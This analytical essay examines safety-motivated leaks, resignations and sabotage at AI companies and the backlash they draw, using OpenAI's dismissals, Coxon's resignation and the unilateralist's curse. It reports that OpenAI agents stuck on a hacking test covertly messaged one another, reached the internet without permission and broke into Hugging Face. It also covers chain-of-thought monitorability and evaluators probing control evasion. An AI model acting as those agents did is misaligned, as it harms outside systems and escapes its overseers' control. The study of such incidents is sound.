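# Strategic backlash from safety-motivated leaks and sabotage at AI companies

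## What a safety-motivated insider might do, and what could follow

A safety-motivated insider is a person with authorised access to an organisation who acts against their employer because they believe its work endangers others. At an AI company, such a person might report a danger to a regulator, resign in public, pass documents to a newspaper or damage the systems under development. Backlash is any response to such an act that sets back the aims of the insider or of others who share them. For example, if someone leaks a memo to slow a dangerous project, the company may then share less information with everybody, including colleagues who were working to reduce the danger.

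OpenAI and Anthropic were the two leading AI companies in September 2026, according to NPR's *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* (2026), and both employ people who think the most capable AI systems could cause a catastrophe. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both, wrote that month that the people building AI sincerely believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Many AI researchers, though not all, hold some version of that view. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter from Korbak, Wang and Balesni to OpenAI's oversight bodies, reports that 394 of the company's employees signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier.

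These people also see things that outsiders cannot. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari et al., 2026) points out that companies use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before any release. Anthropic's staff had an early version of Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. During this internal use, employees are nearly the only people who know what a model can do and how carefully it is being monitored.

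An episode at OpenAI suggests how valuable that knowledge can be. In July 2026 the company's AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks without supervision) hacked Hugging Face, a software platform. Months earlier, two employees had emailed executives to say that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible to release the models on time, according to a New York Times story reprinted as Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026). Outside evaluators, independent organisations that a company lets examine its models or records to assess the risks, somewhat narrow the gap between what insiders and outsiders know. Two of them, METR and Redwood Research, investigated the Hugging Face attack, but they needed OpenAI's invitation to do so.

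### Four kinds of act

A protected disclosure is a report of wrongdoing, to a regulator for example, that the law shields from retaliation. In July 2024, OpenAI insiders objected that the company's non-disclosure agreements appeared to make staff ask permission before raising concerns with regulators. OpenAI insisted that it had never barred such reports, and it published its whistleblowing policy that October, as Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* recounted. Legal protections vary from place to place, and a fear about future catastrophe may not fit any of the categories they cover.

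A public resignation means leaving a job and stating the reasons openly, without releasing confidential material. Coxon did this in September 2026, writing on X that Anthropic and OpenAI were both "gambling with our lives".

A leak passes confidential information to outsiders without permission and outside any legally protected channel. The New York Times story about the ignored emails appears to have relied on a leak, since its reporters had viewed the messages and spoken to workers who were not authorised to talk to them. The recipient matters more than the content here, because the same emails could have been a protected disclosure if sent to a regulator under a whistleblower law.

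Sabotage is deliberately damaging, disabling or degrading an employer's work or equipment. As of early December 2026, there is no publicly confirmed case of safety-motivated sabotage at a leading AI company. The closest case, which had nothing to do with safety, was at ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. ByteDance confirmed in October 2024 that it had fired an intern for interfering with the training of its AI models (Rogelberg 2024, *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern*). The intern was apparently unhappy about how the company allocated its resources (Quinn, *ByteDance Sacks Intern After AI Interference*).

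ByteDance denied rumours that the damage exceeded $10 million and said that its commercial operations, including its large language models, were unaffected. It also informed the intern's university and industry bodies, according to BBC News' *TikTok owner sacks intern for sabotaging AI project* (2024). Most public information about the case therefore comes from a company with good reason to play down the damage. Other employers may have kept similar incidents quiet, so the empty record is weaker evidence than it looks. Delaney and colleagues' guide lists sabotage of internal AI research among the main harms that a rogue employee could cause.

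### Five routes of backlash

The most direct response is secrecy. After a leak, executives will tend to let fewer people see sensitive documents, because they fear losing ground to competitors or foreign states. In October 2026 federal prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with trying to record conversations in an executive conference room. DiMolfetta and Croxton (2026), in *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI’s insider threat problem*, reported researchers' view that AI companies need tighter controls on employees' access to sensitive information. Nobody has attributed a safety motive to the engineer, but the remedy would be much the same after a safety-motivated leak. Such restrictions badly hamper safety staff, the employees who study or reduce the dangers of a company's AI systems, because they can't assess a model or training plan that they aren't allowed to see. They also hamper outside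 evaluators, who depend on the company's willingness to share information.

A company's security department carries out any closer monitoring of safety staff, usually through an insider-threat programme, an organised effort to vet, monitor and restrict the company's own people. Such programmes exist because someone with authorised access is already past the outer defences. Delaney and colleagues sort the evidence about insider threats under means, motive and opportunity, and they recommend that companies report confidentially to regulators on their vetting, their records of security violations and their monitoring. They don't propose treating worry about AI as a warning sign, but a security officer who thinks in terms of motive could easily do so. Safety staff also stand out because their work often involves talking to people outside the company. The likely result is a chilling effect, in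 which people hold back from legitimate speech or work because they fear punishment.

Recruiters and managers could respond by hiring fewer people who worry about AI risk. A recruiter cannot tell which applicant will leak, and might fall back on visible signs such as a past job at a safety nonprofit or a signature on a petition. Every applicant who shares the sign would then be penalized for one person's act, and the company would end up with fewer employees inclined to object to anything. This route is the most speculative of the five, because no documented case has come to light of an AI company turning down applicants on these grounds. The same reasoning has, however, been applied to another group. Two days after prosecutors announced the charge against the OpenAI engineer, a Saudi national, the conservative site HotAir published *How Many Foreign Workers at US AI Firms Are Spies?* (Sexton,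 2026), a headline that extended the suspicion from one accused man to foreign workers in general.

An extreme act can discredit the safety movement politically by giving an argument to officials, investors and commentators who already oppose it. The best evidence for this concerns an outsider. In April 2026 a 20-year-old man allegedly threw a firebomb at the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Two days later Sriram Krishnan, a White House AI adviser, wrote that "the doomers" should look hard at what they had helped to incite, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (2026). The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home* (2026) reported that the campaign group PauseAI condemned the attack and said the suspect's only involvement had been 34 messages on its public chat server, which he had joined about two years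 earlier. Goldman's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026) reported that PauseAI and a second group, Stop AI, still faced questions. Agustín Covarrubias of Kairos, a nonprofit that encourages people to work on AI risks, rejected blame for the safety community but argued that preventing radicalisation had to be a continuing effort. The reaction to an insider might well be weaker, because a leak is far milder than a firebombing and an insider has credibility that the suspect lacked, but in this case blame spread from one man to a whole field within days.

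Governments respond through securitization, treating an issue as a matter of national security and so justifying secrecy and exceptional controls. Officials did this at once in the OpenAI recording case. The Department of Justice press release *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) quoted Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton as saying that the case underscored why "winning the global super intelligence race is a national security prerogative". *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device* (Tucker, 2026) reported that the complaint did not explain what the engineer wanted the recordings for. Many people who fear AI want companies and governments to agree on a slower pace. If officials come to see the technology mainly as a race to win and a secret to guard, those agreements become harder to reach, and the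 public learns less about the systems.

In all five routes, much of the harm falls on colleagues who were not involved. By the time new rules are introduced, the person who acted has often resigned, lost their job or gone to court, and the rules bind the people who remain. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 on grounds they dispute, wrote that their former colleagues had become afraid to speak and to work in ways that had been normal a week before. They also worried that the company might use the dismissals to justify giving outside evaluators less access.

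### Scrutiny, delay and the right comparison

These costs have to be weighed against two claimed benefits. The first is scrutiny, meaning that regulators, lawmakers, journalists or evaluators examine something they would otherwise have missed. An inquiry, hearing or binding rule that draws on the insider's specific information would be good evidence of this. News coverage is weaker evidence, because attention can fade without the company changing anything. The second benefit is delay. Showing it would require a date that slipped, some reason to think the act caused the slip, and a sign that a competitor did not simply get there first. A delay reduces danger only if somebody uses the time, for instance to finish a safety test or pass a law. If ByteDance's account is true, the sabotage there did not delay the company's commercial models.

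A fair judgment of an act also compares it with the best alternative open to the same person at the time, such as another internal warning, an approach to the board, a protected disclosure, or a public resignation. Nearly any act looks useful compared with doing nothing. If the story about the ignored emails led to an investigation, the leak deserves credit only for what a complaint to a regulator would not have achieved.

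Sometimes the alternatives to leaking are poor. The two OpenAI employees had already tried internal channels without success. Transformer's writer, a journalist who had covered the Snowden documents, observed that almost all whistleblowers try an official channel before they approach the press or legislators. A leak therefore deserves less credit when a good channel was available, and more when every channel had failed.

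Before attributing a later event to an insider's act, one has to weigh the other possible causes, which are strong in the AI industry. *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026) reports that Anthropic hired nine people for counterintelligence work in 2024, 14 in 2025 and 33 in 2026 up to mid-November. The stated reason is espionage. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) describes the same trend across the leading companies. The hiring was already growing before the quarrels over leaks in autumn 2026, which someone who looked only at that year's jump might take to be the cause.

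Cause and effect are even harder to separate at OpenAI in October 2026. News of the three dismissals broke on 9 October, the same day the FBI arrested the engineer in the recording case, and the company was still dealing with the Hugging Face attack. Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026) reports that the company had begun to change its approach to security by early November, and that employees had been asking for better security since before ChatGPT launched in late 2022. Some of them thought the controls were so lax that foreign governments could get sensitive information. Tighter security was part of what worried insiders wanted, so it would be a mistake to call all of it backlash. It is also hard to tell how much good insiders' actions did. Lawmakers from both parties responded to Coxon's resignation, but it came just as the public was learning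 how serious the Hugging Face attack had been.

### The unilateralist's curse

The unilateralist's curse arises when many people can each act alone on their own estimate of the common good. The person most optimistic about acting then decides for everyone. The more people who can act, the more likely it is that at least one of them does harm by mistake.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, set this out in a small model. An act has a true value V, which is negative if the act does more harm than good. Each of N people estimates V with some random error and acts if the estimate is positive. If each person has a chance p of wrongly judging a harmful act to be good, the chance that at least one of them does so is 1 − (1 − p)^N. If V is −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, p is about 16%.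 The chance of a mistaken act is then about 50% with four people and, by the same formula, about 97% with twenty. Nobody in the model is selfish or biased. The model also covers cases where one person can spoil what a group is doing, which fits sabotage fairly well.

Backlash makes each mistake more harmful. In the model, the harm ends with the act, but in a company a mistaken leak may also lead to tighter access and closer monitoring for everyone else. The next insider, who may have a better case, may then find fewer people willing to listen. The person deciding whether to act is poorly placed to judge this additional harm, because most of it affects other people and comes later. The problem is worse when an act is irreversible, as Bostrom and colleagues noted, and nobody can recall a published document. A protected disclosure carries less of this risk because a regulator can make its own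 assessment before anything becomes public.

Bostrom and colleagues proposed a principle of conformity, under which people in this position should make themselves less ready to act alone, for example by imagining a vote among everyone who could do the same. They conceded a counterexample in Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret record of the Vietnam War, and would presumably have lost such a vote among colleagues with the same clearance. An essay titled *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* uses that concession to argue that the historical record favours people who act alone. Bostrom and colleagues replied that successes may simply be easier to remember than failures, and that the imagined vote could include outsiders, many of whom might have backed Ellsberg. They added that even a good historical record would not undermine their argument. If people in the past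 deferred too much to authority, the curse may have helped by pushing them closer to the right amount of independent action, but it could still do harm where that deference has weakened.

The arithmetic probably overstates the danger inside a single company, because colleagues share evidence and talk to one another, so their errors are far from independent. Under the principle, an insider should treat the silence of equally informed colleagues as a sign that they judged the act harmful. The more serious problem seems to be that some of them may have kept quiet out of fear. The stronger the chilling effect, the less an insider can infer from their silence.

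## Safety researchers dismissed from OpenAI over alleged leaks

OpenAI has twice dismissed safety researchers over their handling of confidential information, first in April 2024 and again in the autumn of 2026. Those who have spoken publicly deny leaking anything, and OpenAI has not published its evidence. The two episodes therefore show how a company acts on suspicion, but provide little evidence of what would follow a proven leak by safety staff. Somebody did leak information about a new OpenAI model shortly before the 2026 dismissals, and the three researchers who then lost their jobs say the leak damaged their safety work.

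### The 2024 dismissals

In April 2024, the technology news site The Information reported that OpenAI had fired two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information. Its source was one unnamed person with knowledge of the situation. Aschenbrenner was on a team that worked on keeping AI safe for society. Izmailov worked on reasoning and had earlier spent time on the safety team. The reporters could not say what either man had allegedly leaked. They noted that Aschenbrenner was an ally of the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, who had taken part in a failed attempt to remove Sam Altman as chief executive the previous autumn, so company politics may have played some part in the firings.

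Aschenbrenner gave his account that June on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast. He said the alleged leak was a brainstorming document that he had shared with outside researchers about six months earlier, after removing the confidential parts. OpenAI objected to a line about planning for artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people) by 2027 or 2028. Aschenbrenner replied that his team had already announced that timetable publicly. The company also said he had been unforthcoming during its investigation. He said this was because he had not remembered whom he had sent the document to.

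Aschenbrenner said another document mattered more in his firing, a memo he had written warning that OpenAI's security was too weak to keep out Chinese spies. By his account, he shared it with the board after a major security incident, and the human resources department gave him a formal warning for doing so. When OpenAI later fired him, he said, he heard that the memo was why he was fired rather than warned again. OpenAI told The New York Times that July that his security concerns had not led to his departure. Aschenbrenner had a grievance because he lost equity worth close to a million dollars, but he had chosen not to sign the exit documents that would have let him keep it.

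There is little evidence that a crackdown followed. OpenAI's formal protections for people who raise concerns grew over the next two years. The company opened an anonymous reporting line in the same month as the dismissals, and its published policy forbids retaliation and confirms that employees may report to government agencies. OpenAI had expanded the policy by January 2026. *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), from AIWI, a group that reviews such policies, called it the most comprehensive among the leading AI companies. The dismissals probably had little to do with these changes, because OpenAI was also being criticised in 2024 for exit agreements that stopped former staff from speaking against it. A reporting line is also not much help to a researcher who wants outside experts to comment on a draft, which is what Aschenbrenner says he was doing.

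In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published a letter asking the companies not to retaliate against staff who make confidential information about risks public after other channels have failed. Joshua Achiam, a researcher at OpenAI who shared their worries about AI, called the idea a serious error. He wrote that companies had let their staff talk about catastrophe in public for years on the single condition that nobody shared confidential information. If safety researchers claimed a right to break that condition, product teams would stop inviting them to sensitive meetings. This could happen without any order or ill will toward safety staff, if each product manager simply decided that a meeting would go more smoothly without them.

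### The Hugging Face investigation

The 2026 case began with the attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI described in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). OpenAI's agents were taking a cybersecurity test that required them to break into software and retrieve a hidden answer. The test had 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. Agents that got stuck on these found ways to leave messages for one another and to reach the internet, neither of which OpenAI had intended, and searched other companies' systems for solutions. Hugging Face announced a break-in on 16 July. OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July and said so publicly the next day.

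In late May, an internal team had seen an agent using the improvised message board and some forbidden internet access. The leaders who dealt with a related security incident on 5 July did not realise that the board existed, and the tests resumed. Part of the problem was that important information had not reached the people making decisions. Restricting access to information more tightly, the usual remedy for leaks, would tend to make such failures more common.

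OpenAI then allowed METR and Redwood Research to examine internal records of the attack. Korbak was the technical point of contact for METR, and Balesni also worked on the investigation. The two organisations published their own report on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's. According to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), their report helped show the scale of the attack and how badly the agents had behaved, although its authors called the investigation brief. Outsiders thus learned a good deal about a serious failure with the company's permission and without a leak. The arrangement depended on an employee talking frequently and frankly to people outside the company. Korbak and colleagues wrote that such an investigation had no precedent and that OpenAI was still working out its internal policies while it was under way.

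### The Astra leak and the promise of access

On 1 September, less than a week after the two reports, The Information published an article about OpenAI's Astra model and concerns over how well people could monitor it. Current models write out much of their reasoning in ordinary language before they answer, and researchers call this text a chain of thought. A person or another AI system can read it and may catch a model planning to cheat or deceive. How well a model's reasoning can be checked this way is called its monitorability, and a design that moves more of the reasoning into unreadable internal calculations would weaken it. Korbak had been trying to find out why monitorability had dropped in Astra-class models.

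Pressure on OpenAI grew during September, partly because of Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic. On 12 September Altman said that OpenAI would follow Anthropic in giving independent evaluators "employee-like access". Ten days later the company set out its conditions. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported that it had named four areas of work and seven principles, and that it wanted time to fix problems before evaluators published them. At the end of the month OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed a White House accord of voluntary commitments by AI companies, including one to work with an independent auditor or evaluator.

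OpenAI fired the three researchers two days after that signing, according to the chronology in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), a commentary Koch wrote with Alex Turner and Amber Scorah.

### Three dismissals and the competing accounts

The Wall Street Journal reported the dismissals on 1 October, a week before the dispute became major news. OpenAI first said that the three researchers had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", as quoted in Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026). Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) cited other reports that some of the material might have gone to an outside AI safety organisation. The researchers replied on 8 October with a four-page letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies,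 and each also posted a short account on X.

Korbak said that OpenAI's head of safety called him into a meeting and told him the company no longer trusted him. A security guard took his badge and walked him out. The only reason he was given was how he had communicated with METR, and nobody told him which messages were at fault or put anything in writing. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. He added in the letter that he had made every effort to follow the policies as they stood at the time.

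Balesni had been working on commitments between companies to keep their models monitorable, which required a lot of contact with outsiders. By his account, OpenAI told him in his exit call that he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations" and implied that he had leaked the company's intellectual property. He denied sharing any. According to the letter, he had coordinated the work with board members and senior executives, consulted his managers, and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.

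Wang says her case involved no outsiders. By her account, she had access to an executive's email because she had once helped with recruiting, and the IT department had not removed the access when she asked it to after she no longer needed it. The executive's messages appeared in her inbox, so she opened a sensitive one by accident, and she told the executive within minutes. The letter also mentions a rumour about a shared board-level memo, which the three called mistaken and which OpenAI had never raised with them.

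OpenAI responded on 9 October, writing that the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* quoted its claim that a thorough investigation had established this. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quoted its statement that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The company told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and it did not connect the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face attack. It told NPR that each of the three had broken the rules more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. That wording suggests this work was at least part of the complaint. METR declined to comment.

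These accounts conflict less than they first appear to. Korbak could have told METR things that he believed he was allowed to share but that a written policy forbade, especially if the policy was changing as he worked. OpenAI may have evidence of repeated violations that it cannot release without exposing private or confidential material. It is equally possible that managers who disliked how close the three were to outside groups went looking for violations and found some. The public statements don't establish which of these happened, or that any of the three leaked. OpenAI's public charge of mishandling information is also much broader than leaking and could include opening an email without authorization.

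Balesni's case closely resembles Aschenbrenner's. In both cases, a safety researcher shared a document with outside experts after removing what he judged to be sensitive, and the company later concluded that it could not trust him. By their own accounts, both men were consulting people whose expertise they needed, not trying to expose anything or slow a project. Safety staff have to judge what they can share with outsiders much more often than colleagues in other departments, so strict enforcement of information rules affects them especially hard, even when nobody singles them out.

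### A leak that may have hurt safety work

The three denied being the source for the September article about Astra and said they did not know who was. They wrote that they had no reason to leak the information because the article "undermined our own work on cross-company limits" on models that nobody can monitor. If that is right, a disclosure that looks helpful to AI safety set back people working on the problem it exposed.

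The letter doesn't explain how the damage occurred, but one can imagine how it might have. Suppose a technique makes a model more capable but also hides its reasoning. A company that gives up the technique alone falls behind, so each company will want assurance that the others are giving it up too. To negotiate that, competitors have to tell one another something about their unreleased designs. An article that attributes a strong model to a secret method gives rivals a reason to try the method, and gives executives a reason to say less in the next round of talks in case their words end up in the press.

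The claim calls for caution because it comes from people who were defending themselves against suspicion, and it would help to clear them. They did not name an agreement that collapsed or a company that withdrew. It is also unclear whether the talks would have succeeded without the article. Koch and his co-authors note that OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which the company's own documentation described as harder to monitor, two days after its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said he wanted to prevent a race towards models that nobody can monitor. The release may mean that OpenAI was not close to accepting a binding limit.

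The article may also have done some good. The public learned from it about a loss of safety that few people outside the industry would have known to ask about, and monitorability was openly debated that autumn. It is impossible to say how much of the debate came from the article, since OpenAI published its own findings about Astra and researchers had been warning about the problem since 2025. Korbak and Balesni had helped write the best-known warning, a position paper that called monitorability a "new and fragile opportunity".

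Nobody has publicly identified the source, so the motive is also unknown. If the leaker feared the loss of monitorability, they may well not have known that colleagues were negotiating over it, because such talks are confidential. This would be a practical form of the unilateralist's curse, since other people had the information that counted against leaking, and the leaker could not have asked them without revealing the plan.

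The leak also brought suspicion on three people who deny any part in it. OpenAI dismissed them a month after the article, and they evidently thought enough colleagues blamed them for the leak that they needed to deny it. OpenAI has never said publicly that its investigation began with the article. If it did, the company lost three people working on monitorability and outside evaluation because of the leak, whether or not one of them was responsible.

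### The November agreements

In their letter, the three feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to stop working with METR, or would give outside evaluators much narrower access than Altman had promised. The first fear did not come true. On 9 October, the company said it agreed with the letter's recommendations and still intended to bring evaluators in. On 16 November, it announced agreements with four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, including METR and Apollo Research, which Balesni had helped to found.

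METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run to date of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model learns from rewards. It sets its own priorities within the agreed access. OpenAI has also preliminarily agreed to let METR test the systems that monitor the company's models. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months inside OpenAI, examining whether models try to undermine the controls placed on them. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will review the tests that OpenAI uses to detect deception and similar behaviour. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of AI models, will mainly advise OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, compared this arrangement to contract work.

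These are substantial projects, and no law forced OpenAI to accept them. Still, the second prediction came at least partly true. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. The pilot lasts six weeks. OpenAI approves the staff who take part and decides whether to grant any further access they request. Transluce may not publish results about models that exist only inside the company, which outsiders know least about.

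OpenAI also sees the evaluators' reports before publication and can request a delay or the redaction of confidential information. Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI can ask for the removal of evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because the finding is unfavourable. Apollo and Transluce may tell readers when a redaction has affected their conclusions. Transluce will also publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Its unredacted findings will go to the board's Safety and Security Committee, one of the bodies to which the three dismissed researchers had addressed their letter.

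The tightest limits are on conversations with employees. Apollo may talk freely only to people OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches its team, Apollo must tell OpenAI before any substantial conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. She said employees matter to an evaluator because "they tell you what you're missing." OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, that no industry standards exist yet, and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

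Several of these terms had precedents before the dismissals, so they may not be a consequence of them. OpenAI had asked for time to fix problems before publication on 22 September, when the three still had their jobs. Well before that, companies also controlled what evaluators could reveal. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each participating company approved which non-public information METR could disclose. The White House accord may also explain the terms. Mowshowitz observed that OpenAI presented the November agreements as fulfilling the accord and did not mention Altman's promise. The accord asked only for a partnership with an outside evaluator, which is much easier to provide than employee-level access.

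The rules about employees fit the dismissals better. Six weeks after OpenAI parted with a researcher who said his offence was the way he talked to METR, it required its approval for similar conversations. Any company that lets outsiders into its offices might want such a rule, to protect trade secrets and to keep track of who has learned what. But the rule also means that a worried employee who wants to point an evaluator towards a problem, without leaking to the press or management knowing, cannot do so through Apollo unless they are already on the approved list.

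### Fear among colleagues

The letter's most serious claim was that former colleagues had become afraid to speak. Wang wrote in her post on X that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups "could be next, without being told why". She also wrote that people inside the company were hearing vague rumours meant to discredit the three. OpenAI gave NPR an internal memo in which an unnamed research leader told staff, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

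Both sides had a stake in what they said, and the three no longer worked in the office whose mood they were describing. But their explanation of the fear is persuasive. Employees who know which rule a colleague broke can avoid breaking it, but if the company says only that someone mishandled sensitive information, cautious employees will avoid anything that might count as mishandling it, including legitimate work. This would hold even if every dismissal was justified. The letter therefore asked OpenAI to specify how employees may work with outside organisations.

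There was already some fear at OpenAI in 2024, when all four current employees who signed the letter about confidential information did so anonymously. The company's staff seemed much bolder by July 2026, judging by the 394 who signed the petition for a slower pace. A sharp fall in the number willing to sign something similar now would be fairly good evidence of a chilling effect, as would fewer reports to the anonymous line or a reluctance among safety staff to take on work with evaluators. OpenAI is in the best position to know about the last two. The evaluators may also notice something, but Apollo's terms would make it hard to publish, because an employee's private remark about being afraid is difficult to confirm independently.

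Any change in behaviour would also be hard to attribute to the dismissals alone, because the arrest in the recording case and the tighter security after the Hugging Face attack came at around the same time.

### Secrecy for other reasons

The Financial Times reported in July 2025, well before the quarrels of 2026, that OpenAI had limited how many employees could see sensitive algorithms and new products. The company reportedly did this to guard against foreign espionage and copying by competitors, in particular the Chinese company DeepSeek, which OpenAI accused of training a rival model on the outputs of OpenAI's models.

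That explanation is credible, because competitors and foreign governments have far more to gain from OpenAI's technical secrets than a safety researcher does. According to the Financial Times, OpenAI was already limiting access in 2024, while it developed its o1 model, and sped up the clampdown after DeepSeek released a rival model in January 2025. Copying is a likelier reason for that acceleration than anything Aschenbrenner or Izmailov did. The earlier limits date from the same year as their dismissals, so the two could be connected, but nothing in the reporting suggests that they are.

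OpenAI announced further restrictions after the Hugging Face attack. In its August report, it promised more isolated test environments and tighter control over access to model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), citing the attack and the capabilities of the forthcoming Astra model. Guarding against an AI system that steals credentials requires many of the same controls as guarding against an employee who might. But OpenAI announced these measures before the Astra article appeared and more than a month before the dismissals, so neither can have caused them.

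Most of the new secrecy at OpenAI since 2024 would probably have happened without any leak by safety staff. Two smaller effects, which bear more directly on safety work, are harder to explain in other ways. Three people with unusual knowledge of monitorability and outside evaluation lost their jobs, and the company now decides which of their former colleagues may speak freely to Apollo. Aschenbrenner had himself urged OpenAI to guard its secrets better. By 2025 it was doing so, and the restrictions apply to safety researchers as well as other staff.

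## Jacob Coxon's public resignation from Anthropic

The dismissals at OpenAI leave it unclear how much of the trouble came from alleged leaking and how much from managers finding outspoken safety staff inconvenient. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 helps to separate the two. It drew more attention than any earlier warning from inside an AI company, yet nobody has reported that he released a secret or broke a law. The backlash he met gives a rough idea of how much an insider can expect for a lawful warning. A leaker would have met some backlash for the warning alone, so the effect of leaking should be measured as the backlash beyond that level.

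### The post and the colleagues who agreed

Coxon was 27 and worked on pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of data. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, including the last four months at Anthropic. On Tuesday 8 September he announced on X that he was leaving the company and the industry. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote. He accused both of racing towards superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) that could keep improving itself. The Associated Press' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) quoted his prediction that such systems would soon be able to "hack anything" and gain "real power and resources".

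Coxon's argument was narrower than the headlines suggested. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he thought the companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure they were under, but he did not call it fake. In his view, researchers could see the hazards but carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped. He also thought private companies should not be making this decision alone.

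Press accounts of the post mention no internal document, unreleased result or specific breach of the rules. Coxon told Axios, in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026), that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He worried about what would come next, because a company under pressure to race has to "cut corners". He therefore had few other useful options, since a protected disclosure has to report some wrongdoing, and a regulator would have had little to investigate. Because he objected to the race itself, resigning in public was probably his strongest lawful option.

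Colleagues publicly backed Coxon's post, which might otherwise have passed as one man's opinion. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (the effort to make AI systems reliably do what people intend), replied on X that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. He wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that two of the company's safety researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, also backed Coxon, and that Benton called his account "broadly accurate".

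These replies confirmed that well-placed people at Anthropic share the fear Coxon described, and that the head of the relevant team saw no finished plan, but they did not establish that the fear is correct. Hubinger's figure was a personal estimate, and his remark that the company was trying its best fits poorly with Coxon's charge of irresponsibility. Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, considered complete extinction too unlikely to be worth discussing, although he took AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological threats seriously. He also thought that employees of the leading companies, above all Anthropic, were out of touch in ways that distort their forecasts. If he is right, agreement from three of Coxon's colleagues is weaker evidence than agreement from three outsiders would be.

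Their replies are better evidence about how afraid employees were inside the company. Three serving employees publicly endorsed an attack on Anthropic, and there is no public sign that it punished them. A few weeks later, according to the three researchers OpenAI dismissed, employees there became afraid to speak. The comparison is loose because the companies differ in many ways, but Anthropic could hardly have tolerated such open agreement with Coxon if he had just published its internal documents.

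### Why this warning spread

Coxon's post drew more than 100 million views overnight and more than 150 million by the afternoon of 10 September. When Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, he complained in a post that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products", which drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026 with a warning that "the world is in peril", which drew about one million views in two days. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate, left Google in 2023 to talk freely about the risks. All three were better known in the field than Coxon and had said much the same thing, so neither his standing nor the novelty of his argument can explain the difference.

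In the two months before Coxon posted, OpenAI and Anthropic announced, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of test environments and got into real computer systems. The best-known case was the attack on Hugging Face. In July, more than 1,100 employees of the leading AI companies signed the Pacing the Frontier petition, an open letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founders of Anthropic, and about a third of them (394) worked at OpenAI. There were also nationwide protests against data centres that month. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* covered the escapes, the letter and the protests.

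The letter is an important rival explanation for the political response in September, because it had already put on record what Coxon said his colleagues believed. It was also much stronger evidence than one man's resignation, since over a thousand people had signed it, some of them very senior. But a petition asking the government for pacing tools is easy to set aside as a policy matter, and people are more likely to tell their friends about a young man who gave up his job because he thinks his colleagues might get everyone killed.

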